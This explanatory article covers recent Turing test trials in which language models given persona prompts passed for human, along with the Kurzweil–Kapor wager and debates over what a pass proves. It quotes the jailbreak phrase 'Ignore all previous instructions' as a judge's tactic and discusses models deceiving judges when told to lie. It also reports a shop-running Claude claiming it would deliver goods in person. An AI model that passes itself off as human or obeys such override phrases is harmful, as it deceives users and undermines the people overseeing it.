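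The early trials used the easier two-party form. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played *Human or Not*, an online game from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Each player chatted with one hidden party and guessed whether it was a person. Players who faced a bot recognised it about 60% of the time. In a trial that Jones and Bergen ran with two colleagues in 2024, judges took OpenAI's model GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations. The later GPT-4o reached 77%. Both models were instructed to play a human character.

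Jones and Bergen (2026) explain in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* why a score above 50% in a two-party test can overstate how well a machine passes for human. The judge has no real person to compare the machine with, only an idea of how people talk. The judge also doesn't know how many of the hidden parties are machines, so a trusting judge can call them all human and give every machine a perfect score. In a three-party test, the judge has to choose between the person and the machine.

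In two earlier three-party trials, one by a team that included Proudfoot, judges had to choose between a person and an older language model, and they identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

### How Jones and Bergen ran their test

Jones and Bergen posted their first results in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published them with a further experiment in May 2026. The original participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change the pass mark unnoticed after seeing the scores.

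Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human being questioned by another judge. The judge's screen looked like a messaging app split in two, with the person on one side and the machine on the other. The judge sent the first message in both conversations, and messages were limited to 300 characters. Neither the person nor the machine could see the other's messages. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, judges chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Participants didn't learn the right answer between rounds. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, and a typical game contained eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

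The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. A language model can produce a reply much faster than a person can type it, so the software delayed each message according to its length and the length of the previous one. The Loebner organisers had controlled typing speeds for the same reason.

### What the persona prompt changed

All the language models received short instructions to convince the judge that they were human in a Turing test they were about to take. The instructions included background such as recent news, a description of the game and, for the online games, the participants' pay. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played some games with a longer persona prompt, with instructions to answer as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

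Jones and Bergen had found this prompt by testing five prompts on seven models. They then tested the best combinations in new games in the main trial. The results therefore describe the strongest imitators they found, and another model or prompt might well have failed.

| System | All games | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
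| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The percentages are win rates. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Although GPT-4.5 was one of the most advanced models of its time, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group without the prompt.

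Jones and Bergen respond to the objection that the people who wrote the prompt passed the test, rather than the model. They reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions from somebody, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. That answers the objection, since the judges were questioning the whole system and it fooled them. But the prompt did not improve GPT-4.5's mathematics or memory. The same model failed with one set of instructions and passed with another, so a pass does not mark a particular level of capability. A company that promised to stop improving its model once it passed would have to specify whose prompt counted.

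The persona also resembles PARRY's trick, since a shy teenager has an excuse for short, careless replies. In the UC San Diego press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make, which he doesn't think is the kind of problem-solving Turing had in mind. He adds that they may be better at appearing human than at working out what appearing human requires.

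### Why a pass is weak evidence

A machine passes when the judges' results can't be distinguished from guessing, so a small trial or bored judges can help it pass. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a pass amounts to confirming the null hypothesis, the assumption of no difference, which here means a win rate of 50%.

LLaMa's games against the students show how little a pass can establish. With the persona prompt, it won 49 of 108 games. If the judges had been guessing, it would have won 49 or fewer about 19% of the time, so it passed. But the result is also consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%, and at 36% the judges would be right in nearly two games out of three. GPT-4.5 without the persona was also not significantly below 50% among the online participants, with 32 wins in 76 games, but it would have failed if it had won at the same rate over twice as many games.

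ELIZA's results address the worry that bored judges were just guessing. It won only 31 of its 133 games, and guessing would produce so few wins less than once in a million trials. The judges could therefore detect a crude program, though they might still have missed a smaller difference. GPT-4o's low score is more reassuring because the model writes fluent modern English, and the judges still identified it as a machine in almost four games out of five.

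In one trial, language models acted as judges and called nearly everyone they questioned human. Researchers at the Université Paris Cité had seven models each put up to ten questions to a hidden party, which was either another model or one of 20 volunteers. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the 238 tests. The judges recognised a machine in three of the 49 tests in which it had minimal instructions to act human, and in none of those in which it had a detailed persona. This is little evidence of good imitation, because the judges also called people human in 123 of 140 tests, and a judge that always answered "human" would have produced much the same results.

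### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

GPT-4.5's win rate was significantly above 50% among both the students and the online participants. Judges in both groups chose it as the human more often than they would have by guessing, so its result does not depend on confirming a null hypothesis.

Taken literally, such a result means that the judges could tell GPT-4.5 from a person but drew the wrong conclusion. If they had reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5, they would have been right 73% of the time, while their actual verdicts on ELIZA were right 77% of the time. Their impressions of GPT-4.5 therefore carried almost as much information about which party was the machine as their impressions of ELIZA did. To use that information, judges would have needed to know when to reverse their verdicts, and none received feedback that might have taught them.

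Jones and Bergen consider this objection and point out that judges compare each party with their own picture of how people and machines behave, so a machine can fit the picture of a person better than a real person does. Some people also fit it better than others. If two people played against each other, judges might pick one of them as the human most of the time because she was livelier, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't human. Jones and Bergen also wonder whether the human players would have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

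The reply shows that a score of 73% doesn't count against an imitator, but it doesn't make the machine indistinguishable from a human either. LLaMa's 56% is closer to what Turing described, though it is an average of 45% among students and 65% online. A score above 50% is an awkward finishing point for a developer because it depends on the judges' mistaken ideas and could fall as they learn what machines sound like, even if the machine stays the same or improves.

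### Longer games

Jones and Bergen had found some sign that judges did better against LLaMa in longer games, so they ran another trial in which every game lasted 15 minutes instead of five and nobody could finish early. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had deprecated by then, with GPT-5. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games. The typical conversation grew to 22 messages.

Both models passed again with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games, or 59.3%, and LLaMa won 84 of 151, or 55.6%. ELIZA won 16 of 95, or 16.8%.

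All these scores were lower than those from the five-minute games with online participants, in which GPT-4.5 won 76% of its games, LLaMa 65% and ELIZA 27%. LLaMa's drop is small enough to be chance. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but the model and the time limit changed together, so the results don't show which caused it. GPT-5 may be worse at playing a teenager than GPT-4.5 was, which would be unsurprising if OpenAI had been working on other things. Jones and Bergen suggest games of an hour or more, expert judges, cash rewards and practice with feedback, any of which might lower the machines' scores.

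### A trial in Finnish

In May 2026 two researchers in Finland gave judges much more time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes 36 games in which people questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another person in Finnish. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. But the players typed answers as well as questions, because everyone was a judge in one game and a hidden human in another, and they asked only about five questions each.

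The researchers expected the model to fail because its training data contained far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might recognise its style. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

They also had the model write the persona instead of writing one themselves. They gave it the description of the experiment that the human players received and asked it for a prompt that would let a language model play the part. They used that prompt and added one rule, that the model match the length of the human's answer. This trial seems to weaken Bergen's doubt that models can work out how to appear human, although the added rule removed an obvious clue that the model might not have thought to hide.

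The judges did no better than chance. Of their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count. Segersven and Henttonen use an identification ratio, which subtracts the wrong verdicts from the right ones and divides by the total. A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and 0 means chance. Here it was 0.03.

With so few games, that result is also consistent with judges who could identify the human about two times out of three. ChatGPT was the only machine in the trial, so the researchers could not check whether the judges would detect a weak one such as ELIZA. The Finnish result is a pass by the criterion the researchers registered in advance, but it does not meet the stricter standard.

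### What the judges asked

Few modern judges set the kinds of tasks Turing imagined, such as writing a sonnet, doing a sum or choosing a chess move. Jones and Bergen found that judges in the five-minute trials made small talk in 61% of games, asking what the other party did for a living or had done that day. Judges probed opinions, feelings or humour in half the games, and in 19% they asked directly whether the other party was human. Only 12% of games contained questions about knowledge or reasoning.

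Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. The best-known is "Ignore all previous instructions". Weintraub had recommended typing gibberish at PC Therapist more than thirty years earlier. Few judges tried these methods, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so their success doesn't prove that the methods work. Questions about the weather or about human experiences were among the least useful. Language models have learnt from the great deal that people have written about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

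The students were better judges than the online participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but this probably doesn't explain their advantage, because they did better with nearly every kind of question. They also shared a campus with the human they were questioning and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student. Participants who knew about language models or frequently used chatbots were not reliably better at the task.

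Judges most often cited writing style (27% of cases) and conversational flow (23%) to explain their verdicts. Some could report only a feeling. The most accurate verdicts were based on how directly the party answered questions and on what it didn't know. One judge chose correctly because the person didn't know something that any AI should know. To pass, a modern language model has to appear less knowledgeable than it is, much as Turing expected his machine to make deliberate errors in arithmetic.

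Judges in Finland also relied on style, and it misled them. Segersven and Henttonen asked for a verdict after every question and sorted the 178 verdicts by the reasons judges gave. Verdicts based on language had an identification ratio of −0.35, meaning they were wrong much more often than right. To illustrate the problem, the researchers describe a judge who asked what advice each party would give to its ten-year-old self. One reply was missing a comma and used the Finnish equivalent of "gonna", and the other recommended buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge based the verdict on the comma and the slang. Verdicts based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, did somewhat better than chance, with a ratio of 0.14. Those based on what language models can and cannot do had a ratio of 0.29, but there were only 24.

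These ratios suggest that the Finnish judges were not all guessing. Some of their cues pointed to the right answer and others to the wrong one, and the two roughly cancelled out. The ratios also cast doubt on Jones and Bergen's argument that a machine might fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed through superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. If judges believe that slang and typing errors are signs of humanity, a machine can win by producing more of both than a careful person would.

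Judges with specialist knowledge may ask better questions. Segersven ran an imitation game among rock climbers in an earlier study with a different colleague. The language model used the facts and slang of climbing correctly, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

### Judges who only read

A broader study of machine imitation, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 26 October 2026. It compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, in 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. The three language tasks were writing captions for pictures, giving word associations and holding a conversation. The other three were naming the main colour in a scene, listing the objects in it and predicting where somebody would look.

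Most of these judges saw one answer or one finished conversation, without questioning anyone, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. They could tell the difference a little in conversations, but a bias towards answering "human" hid this, and they recognised the machine's side as a machine's only 47% of the time. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that they called the people human 66% of the time and the machines human 53% of the time.

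The researchers also ran a live test much closer to Turing's. Each judge used a phone app to question one person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, with a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 questions. The judges identified the person every time. But when other judges only read conversations, the closely related ChatGPT 3.5 imitated people better than most of the models in the study. A judge who can choose the questions is evidently far harder to fool, so the 72,191 tests mostly measure an easier task than the 1,023 games of Jones and Bergen. In the published version, the live judges did not always identify the person when the model was Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with its safeguards disabled.

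Simple computer classifiers beat the human judges at spotting machines, but the researchers had trained the classifiers on labelled examples and given most of the people no training. In one experiment, people did get feedback. When the researchers retrained a classifier on only as many examples as those people saw, the people did better at judging colour answers, while the classifier still did better on the object and attention tasks. Training probably also explains why these classifiers did better than the language models that failed in the Paris trial, which hadn't been trained for the task.

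Zhang and colleagues also found that how well a system imitated people was almost unrelated to its scores on standard measures of AI performance. A company that set out to raise those scores would have no particular reason to expect a more human-like system, and a company that had built a perfect imitator could still have plenty of capability left to add.

### Machines that speak

Turing kept voices out of his game, and machines still pass only when judges can't hear them. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Volunteers from ten countries and regions talked with the systems in a recording studio, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people listened to these recordings and to conversations between two people, and judged whether one of the speakers was human.

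Listeners judged the nine systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. None of the systems came close to passing, even though listeners could not ask questions and the researchers had excluded recordings in which a system identified itself as a machine.

The systems made sense and remembered what the other speaker had said, but listeners could recognize them by how they sounded. Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they seldom said "um", hedged or took an audible breath. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. In the text trials, such knowledge had made no consistent difference. The study stopped collecting judgments in September 2025, so newer voices may do better.

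A live video test would be even harder to pass, because the judge could watch the speaker's face and interrupt. If a company announces that its own avatar has passed such a test, the claim is unverified until outsiders can run the test and check whether the judges can identify a weaker system as a machine.

### Which models the trials cover

| Trial | Models | What the judges did |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, five minutes | GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o | questioned a machine and a person in English |
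| Jones and Bergen, 15 minutes | GPT-5, LLaMa-3.1-405B | the same |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | questioned a machine and a person in Finnish |
| Zhang and colleagues, live test | GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | questioned a machine and a person in a phone app |
| Zhang and colleagues, longer conversations | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, LLaMA 3.3 and others | read conversations |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and six others | listened to recordings |

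ChatGPT 5.2 is the newest model in these trials, but it was tested only in the small Finnish study. GPT-5 is the newest model to pass in a trial that included ELIZA as a check. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini took part only in trials where people just read or listened, or where the judge was a machine, so these results don't show whether either would pass Turing's version. A model later than ChatGPT 5.2 would not necessarily do better, given GPT-4.5's poor results without a persona and GPT-5's lower score with one.

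University researchers, not the developers, set the pass mark in every three-party trial that a model passed, and their rules didn't require OpenAI or Meta to do anything when a model reached it. The research also moves more slowly than the companies do. Jones and Bergen's paper was published in a journal fourteen months after its first version appeared, and OpenAI had moved on from the highest-scoring model before they could finish their longer test.

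## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager and the dispute over what a pass proves

Most of the games in which language models passed lasted five or fifteen minutes. In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor set out a far longer version of the test and bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass it by 2029. Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, said yes. Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, said no. Their bet was the first on the Long Bets register of the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. The money will go to charity. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) names the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, as the recipient if Kapor wins, and the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

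### The rules

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three, with one member for each bettor and a third whom those two choose, appoints three judges and three "human foils", people whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges text messages with each foil and with the computer for two hours apiece, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 per trial. A full session needs at least three trials. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories, but the foils may not use a computer to enhance their intelligence, so they can't paste in a chatbot's answers.

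Each judge then labels each of the four parties human or machine, and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

If the judges rank the computer 1, 3 and 4, for example, its median rank is 3. Two foils can't both have a median of 4, so the computer meets the second condition even though one judge ranked it the least human.

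A computer that imitates humans perfectly could still fail. If the judges couldn't tell it from the humans, ranked everyone at random and labeled only the lowest-ranked party a machine, the computer would pass a single trial 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time. The rules require at least three trials but don't state how many the computer has to win. It would win at least one of three trials about 92% of the time, but all three only about 18% of the time. The committee will have to set the number of wins required, and its choice could decide the bet.

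| | The wager | Jones and Bergen's five-minute trials |
|---|---|---|
| Parties that a judge compares | one computer and three people | one machine and one person |
| Time | two hours with each party | five minutes for both conversations together |
| Who judges | three people whom a committee selects | students and paid online participants |
| Amount of evidence | at least three trials, with three judges in each | 1,023 games |
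| Pass mark | both conditions above | a win rate not significantly below 50% |

A judge in the five-minute trials had about two and a half minutes with each party. A judge in the wager has two hours with each, enough to ask for a childhood story in the first hour and return to its details in the second. The wager is therefore a harder test, but it would produce only a handful of verdicts, so luck would affect the result more. The Finnish games were also longer than the five-minute trials, but their judges asked only about five questions each.

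### What each man expected

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), his essay for the bet, Kapor observed that a text conversation can cover anything in human experience, but a computer has no body, senses or feelings. He argued that most of what people know about physical and emotional life is tacit, so they never write it down and a machine that learnt by scanning books would never find it. A smart, determined judge could expose the machine by asking about such things. Kapor accepted that a computer might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win *Jeopardy!*, because those mainly require recalling facts.

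Kurzweil thought written language could represent all human thinking. He argued that a competent judge can change subjects and probe any of them, so no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would let a machine pass a properly designed test. He expected engineers to build a machine that could pass by scanning the brain, copying its methods and then educating the copy.

Neither man foresaw how machines would first pass. Language models learnt mostly from text, which Kapor had thought insufficient, and their developers did not work from brain scans. The Finnish trial, which relied on local culture, tested something like Kapor's argument. Segersven and Henttonen collected 66 correct verdicts, 70 incorrect ones and 42 from judges who couldn't decide. Questions about personal life helped a little, as Kapor would have predicted, though not nearly enough to make the judges reliable. But five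 questions from a volunteer are a weak test of what Kapor had in mind. The trials also count against Kurzweil's claim about tricks, because GPT-4.5 needed a persona prompt to pass. He could answer that a five-minute game isn't properly designed.

Kurzweil also argued that a computer that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it". He estimated that electronic circuits were already at least ten million times faster than the signals between brain cells. Machines can also copy knowledge to one another instantly and read everything that people have published. A machine that could pass the test would therefore already exceed people in other ways, and it would keep growing in capacity. If he is right, passing the test would not give developers a natural stopping point.

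The first half of that prediction has held up well, although events happened in a different order. Benjamin Bergen, who ran the trials with Jones, told UC San Diego that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. Kurzweil pictured a machine that would catch up with people in every ability and then pull ahead, but models surpassed people in speed and breadth of knowledge before they could pass. The machines that passed were still behind people in other abilities, so passing the test doesn't show that a machine has caught up in all of them.

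The bet remains open until the end of 2029. When Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, Kurzweil neither conceded nor claimed victory. He posted a transcript to show the program's weaknesses and, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), expected a long period of dubious claims. Neither Jones and Bergen nor the Finnish researchers followed the wager's rules, so their results can't settle it. Kurzweil or any member of the committee may call a test session early if they raise the money, and the rules provide for a final session in 2029. Forecasters favour Kurzweil. In August 2025, those answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the public forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass on the wager's terms in time.

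### A machine that only looks up its answers

Even if Kurzweil wins, people could still disagree about whether the machine is intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass with no intelligence at all. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Each time the judge types a message, the machine picks a conversation from the list that matches everything said so far and types the next line. The machine would always have a sensible reply, but Block argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence its replies displayed would belong to the programmers.

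The obvious objection to Block's table is that nobody could build it. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit of information per character. At that rate, a 300-character message, the longest that Jones and Bergen allowed, could take about 2^300, or roughly 10^90, sensible forms. The observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms, so the table would need more entries than there are atoms just to cover one message of that length. René Descartes made a similar argument in the seventeenth century, with organs in place of table entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which he held that reason works in every situation, whereas a machine would need a separate organ for each one, and that no machine could in practice have enough of them.

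Block knew that his machine was impossible in practice, but he was arguing about the concept of intelligence, so he needed only one imaginable case of a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Shieber, the Loebner referee, answered in 2007 that a pass could still be good evidence of intelligence if we also know that the machine is of a feasible size. A small machine can't have stored all its answers in advance, so it must have some general way of producing them. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for instance, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and would fit on an ordinary hard disk.

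The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects this reply in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He writes that once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large it must be is an open question, and that language models prove it needn't be larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's argument shows that a pass doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but it gives little reason to think that a machine small enough to exist passed by looking up its answers.

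### Questions that only a human could answer

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, objected in 1990 that the test was too hard, and hard in the wrong way. He proposed asking the hidden parties to rate on a scale how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal or a computer company, or how well dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. People can answer such questions without knowing how, because they draw on associations they have built up by living in the world. The judge would put the questions to a sample of people beforehand and see which hidden party came closer to their average. French thought a machine could match that average only if it had experienced the world as we have.

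French concluded that the test detects human intelligence and would miss any other kind. In his parable, seagulls are the only flying things on an island, and its people decide to define flight by experiment. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a seagull and the other a candidate. The candidate counts as able to fly only if nobody can tell which screen is which, so aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail.

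Peter Turney, a Canadian computer scientist, replied in 2001 with a program that answered some of French's questions. It had no body or experience. It counted how often words occurred near one another on about 350 million web pages and turned the counts into ratings. People leave traces of their associations in what they write, even when they don't mean to describe them. This also answers much of Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge, and language models learn from far more text than Turney's program did.

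Turney undermined French's claim that such questions are beyond a machine without a body, but he didn't show that a machine could answer them convincingly for hours, and the judges in the recent trials mostly made small talk. French's parable is better supported, because Turing accepted that a thinking machine might fail the test, and GPT-4.5 did poorly when it had no persona.

### Whether imitation is a sensible goal

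The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected on more practical grounds, writing in 1995 that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats the line with approval in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. Hayes and Ford thought AI should build machines that extend what people can do, and machines are most useful for that where they differ from us. A calculator that made human mistakes at human speed would be more lifelike but less useful. They later compared AI with aviation, where inventors succeeded after they stopped copying birds and studied lift and control.

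Even if all this is true, the test can still be informative. Turing proposed it as a criterion, and a criterion can be useful without being anyone's goal. The test also has an advantage over the fixed lists of questions that developers use to compare models. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) explains that a model may score well on a fixed list because it memorised training data, while a judge can ask something new and follow up on the answer.

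Developers who share Hayes and Ford's view would have no reason to stop improving their systems when one passed, and might not run the test at all.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), which opens with GPT-4.5's pass. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test trials) answer yes. They argue that current language models have general intelligence if individual people do.

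Chen and his colleagues base this claim on more than the pass. Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, describes a "cascade" of evidence in three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people have ever made. Chen and his colleagues think the best models meet the first two tiers, and that this is already more than we ask of people before calling them intelligent. Most of their case would still hold for a model that met the expert tier but always gave itself away in conversation, so the pass is the least important part of it.

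*Nature* published several replies. Marcus wrote one with Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies how information spreads, and Valerio Capraro, who studies human behaviour. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the three accuse Chen's group of confusing good scores with intelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, originally meant reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but people don't conclude from this that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria. Unlike the models, the people became less confident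 when the evidence was thin or conflicting.

The news-source study provides good evidence for the narrow conclusion that a short test is a poor guide to unfamiliar situations. Two judges who reach their answers differently can agree on the cases in a test and disagree on a new one. Other parts of the reply will soon be out of date because they list things that the models of early 2026 could not do.

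Vannacci (2026) made a different objection in the same journal, in *AI and the human mind*. He writes that we have no alternative explanation for human thought, but we do have one for language models, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text. In his view, that mechanism explains their behaviour without supposing that they understand. But we can know that engineers rewarded a network for predicting text without knowing what it learnt to do to earn that reward. Natural selection shaped human brains by rewarding reproduction, and we don't conclude from this that people never think. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose.

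Maudlin puts a similar worry more persuasively. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that a nearby workshop makes convincing wax apples. In the same way, he argues, conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a creature that grew up and went to school, but weaker evidence in a product that engineers trained on human conversation. The worry is especially strong for the Turing test, where the machine is told to seem human, and weaker for a new mathematical proof, which is correct or incorrect no matter who wrote it.

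Some critics doubt the question itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that a mind is defined by what it does, which a reader is free to reject. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) develops the same idea, arguing that an AI may combine superhuman ability in one field with subhuman performance in another, and make surprising errors even where it excels, so no single scale can rank it against people. If that is right, a system will reach human level at different times for different tasks, and developers will have no single point at which they could decide to stop.

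### Are the judges simply gullible?

Marcus had dismissed the pass as soon as Jones and Bergen announced it in 2025. He calls the Turing test a test of human gullibility. He writes that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. He compares GPT-4.5, which played a slangy introvert, with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a Ukrainian boy, and notes that Goostman contributed nothing lasting to AI.

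Gullibility alone can't explain the results, because the judges usually recognised ELIZA. Marcus writes that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when the model had no persona, but GPT-4o finished only two percentage points behind, a difference well within chance, and GPT-4.5 without a persona finished ahead. Marcus is right that the judges were mostly untrained and had very little time. The wager would give judges more time, and its committee could appoint experienced ones, though the rules don't require it. If a machine then won, Marcus would need a better explanation than gullibility.

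He would prefer the "comprehension challenge" he proposed in 2014, in which a machine watches a television programme and answers questions about it, such as who is lying to whom. In 2025 he estimated that a careful version would cost $25 million to $50 million, because people would have to keep writing new questions as viewers discussed each programme online.

### Suleyman's million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a substitute that is even simpler to score. In 2023, while running the start-up Inflection AI, he doubted that the Turing test was still "a meaningful milestone", because it shows what a machine can say but very little about what it can do. In his own test, an AI is given $100,000 and must make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to find out what sells, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer, and advertise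 and ship the goods, with little human help. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence", which he placed somewhere between today's chatbots and AGI.

Unlike the Turing test, this test has no ceiling at human level, since an AI that made $1 million could go on to make $2 million. But one success might come from a lucky product or fraud, and a failure wouldn't show that the AI is below human level, because very few people could multiply their money by ten in a few months. Chen and his colleagues also warn against judging intelligence by profit, which they regard as one possible result of intelligence.

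Early trials of AI shopkeepers fell far short of Suleyman's target. In the spring of 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost roughly a fifth of its $1,000 starting budget, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. At one point it told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Later Claude models ran the shop better, with more tools and a second AI supervising. These 2025 systems had tiny budgets and are a poor guide to what an agent could do with $100,000 in late 2026. But models were passing for human in conversation at about the same time as the first trial, which shows how far apart the two tests are.

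### Humanlikeness and deception

Benjamin Bergen thinks the way models pass should change our view of what the test measures. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he told UC San Diego. But *HAL* (2026), a paper on training models to seem more human, calls the test only "an imperfect proxy for humanlikeness". Its researchers gave the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games to language models, asked them which party was the human and collected 2,735 reasons for the answers. They wanted to list the traits that separate people from machines, as a first step towards training those traits into a model.

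A pass shows that a machine can take a person's place in a short typed conversation with a stranger, even when the stranger knows that one of the two parties is a machine. Outside an experiment, people seldom have that warning or a real human for comparison, so they will probably do worse at spotting the machine. A pass in text doesn't show that a machine could pass in speech, and none of the talking systems that Li and colleagues tested came close. It also doesn't show that a machine could fool a colleague or a friend, who would have weeks to notice that something was wrong.

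A pass also shows that a machine can deceive. Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models", and thinks they seem very good at it. The researchers told the models to lie, so the result isn't evidence that they wish to. Their ability to deceive gives a developer reason to be cautious about who can use its models and for what. But a company that sells models for writing software or doing research would learn almost nothing from a pass about whether its next model could do that work better.

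## What OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 after it passed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and on 31 March Jones and Bergen posted results showing that it had passed the Turing test. On 14 April, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from outside developers, giving cost as the main reason. It kept GPT-4.5 in its own chatbot and went on releasing stronger models.

### When GPT-4.5 disappeared, and for whom

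OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to ChatGPT subscribers and to software developers, who could build it into their own products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI removed the model from the API in July 2025 and from ChatGPT almost a year later.

At launch, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" and "our largest, and best model for chat, yet". At first, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use it in ChatGPT. According to Techzine's *GPT-4.5 via API is nearing its end*, GPT-4.5 cost so much to run that OpenAI was already considering in February whether to keep it in the API for long. Jones and Bergen had not yet posted their results, so passing the test can't have caused that doubt.

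OpenAI's *Deprecations* entry for 14 April lists 14 July as the shutdown date for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 as its replacement, so developers had GPT-4.5 for about four and a half months. In June a spokesperson told VentureBeat (2025) that there were no plans to remove it from ChatGPT.

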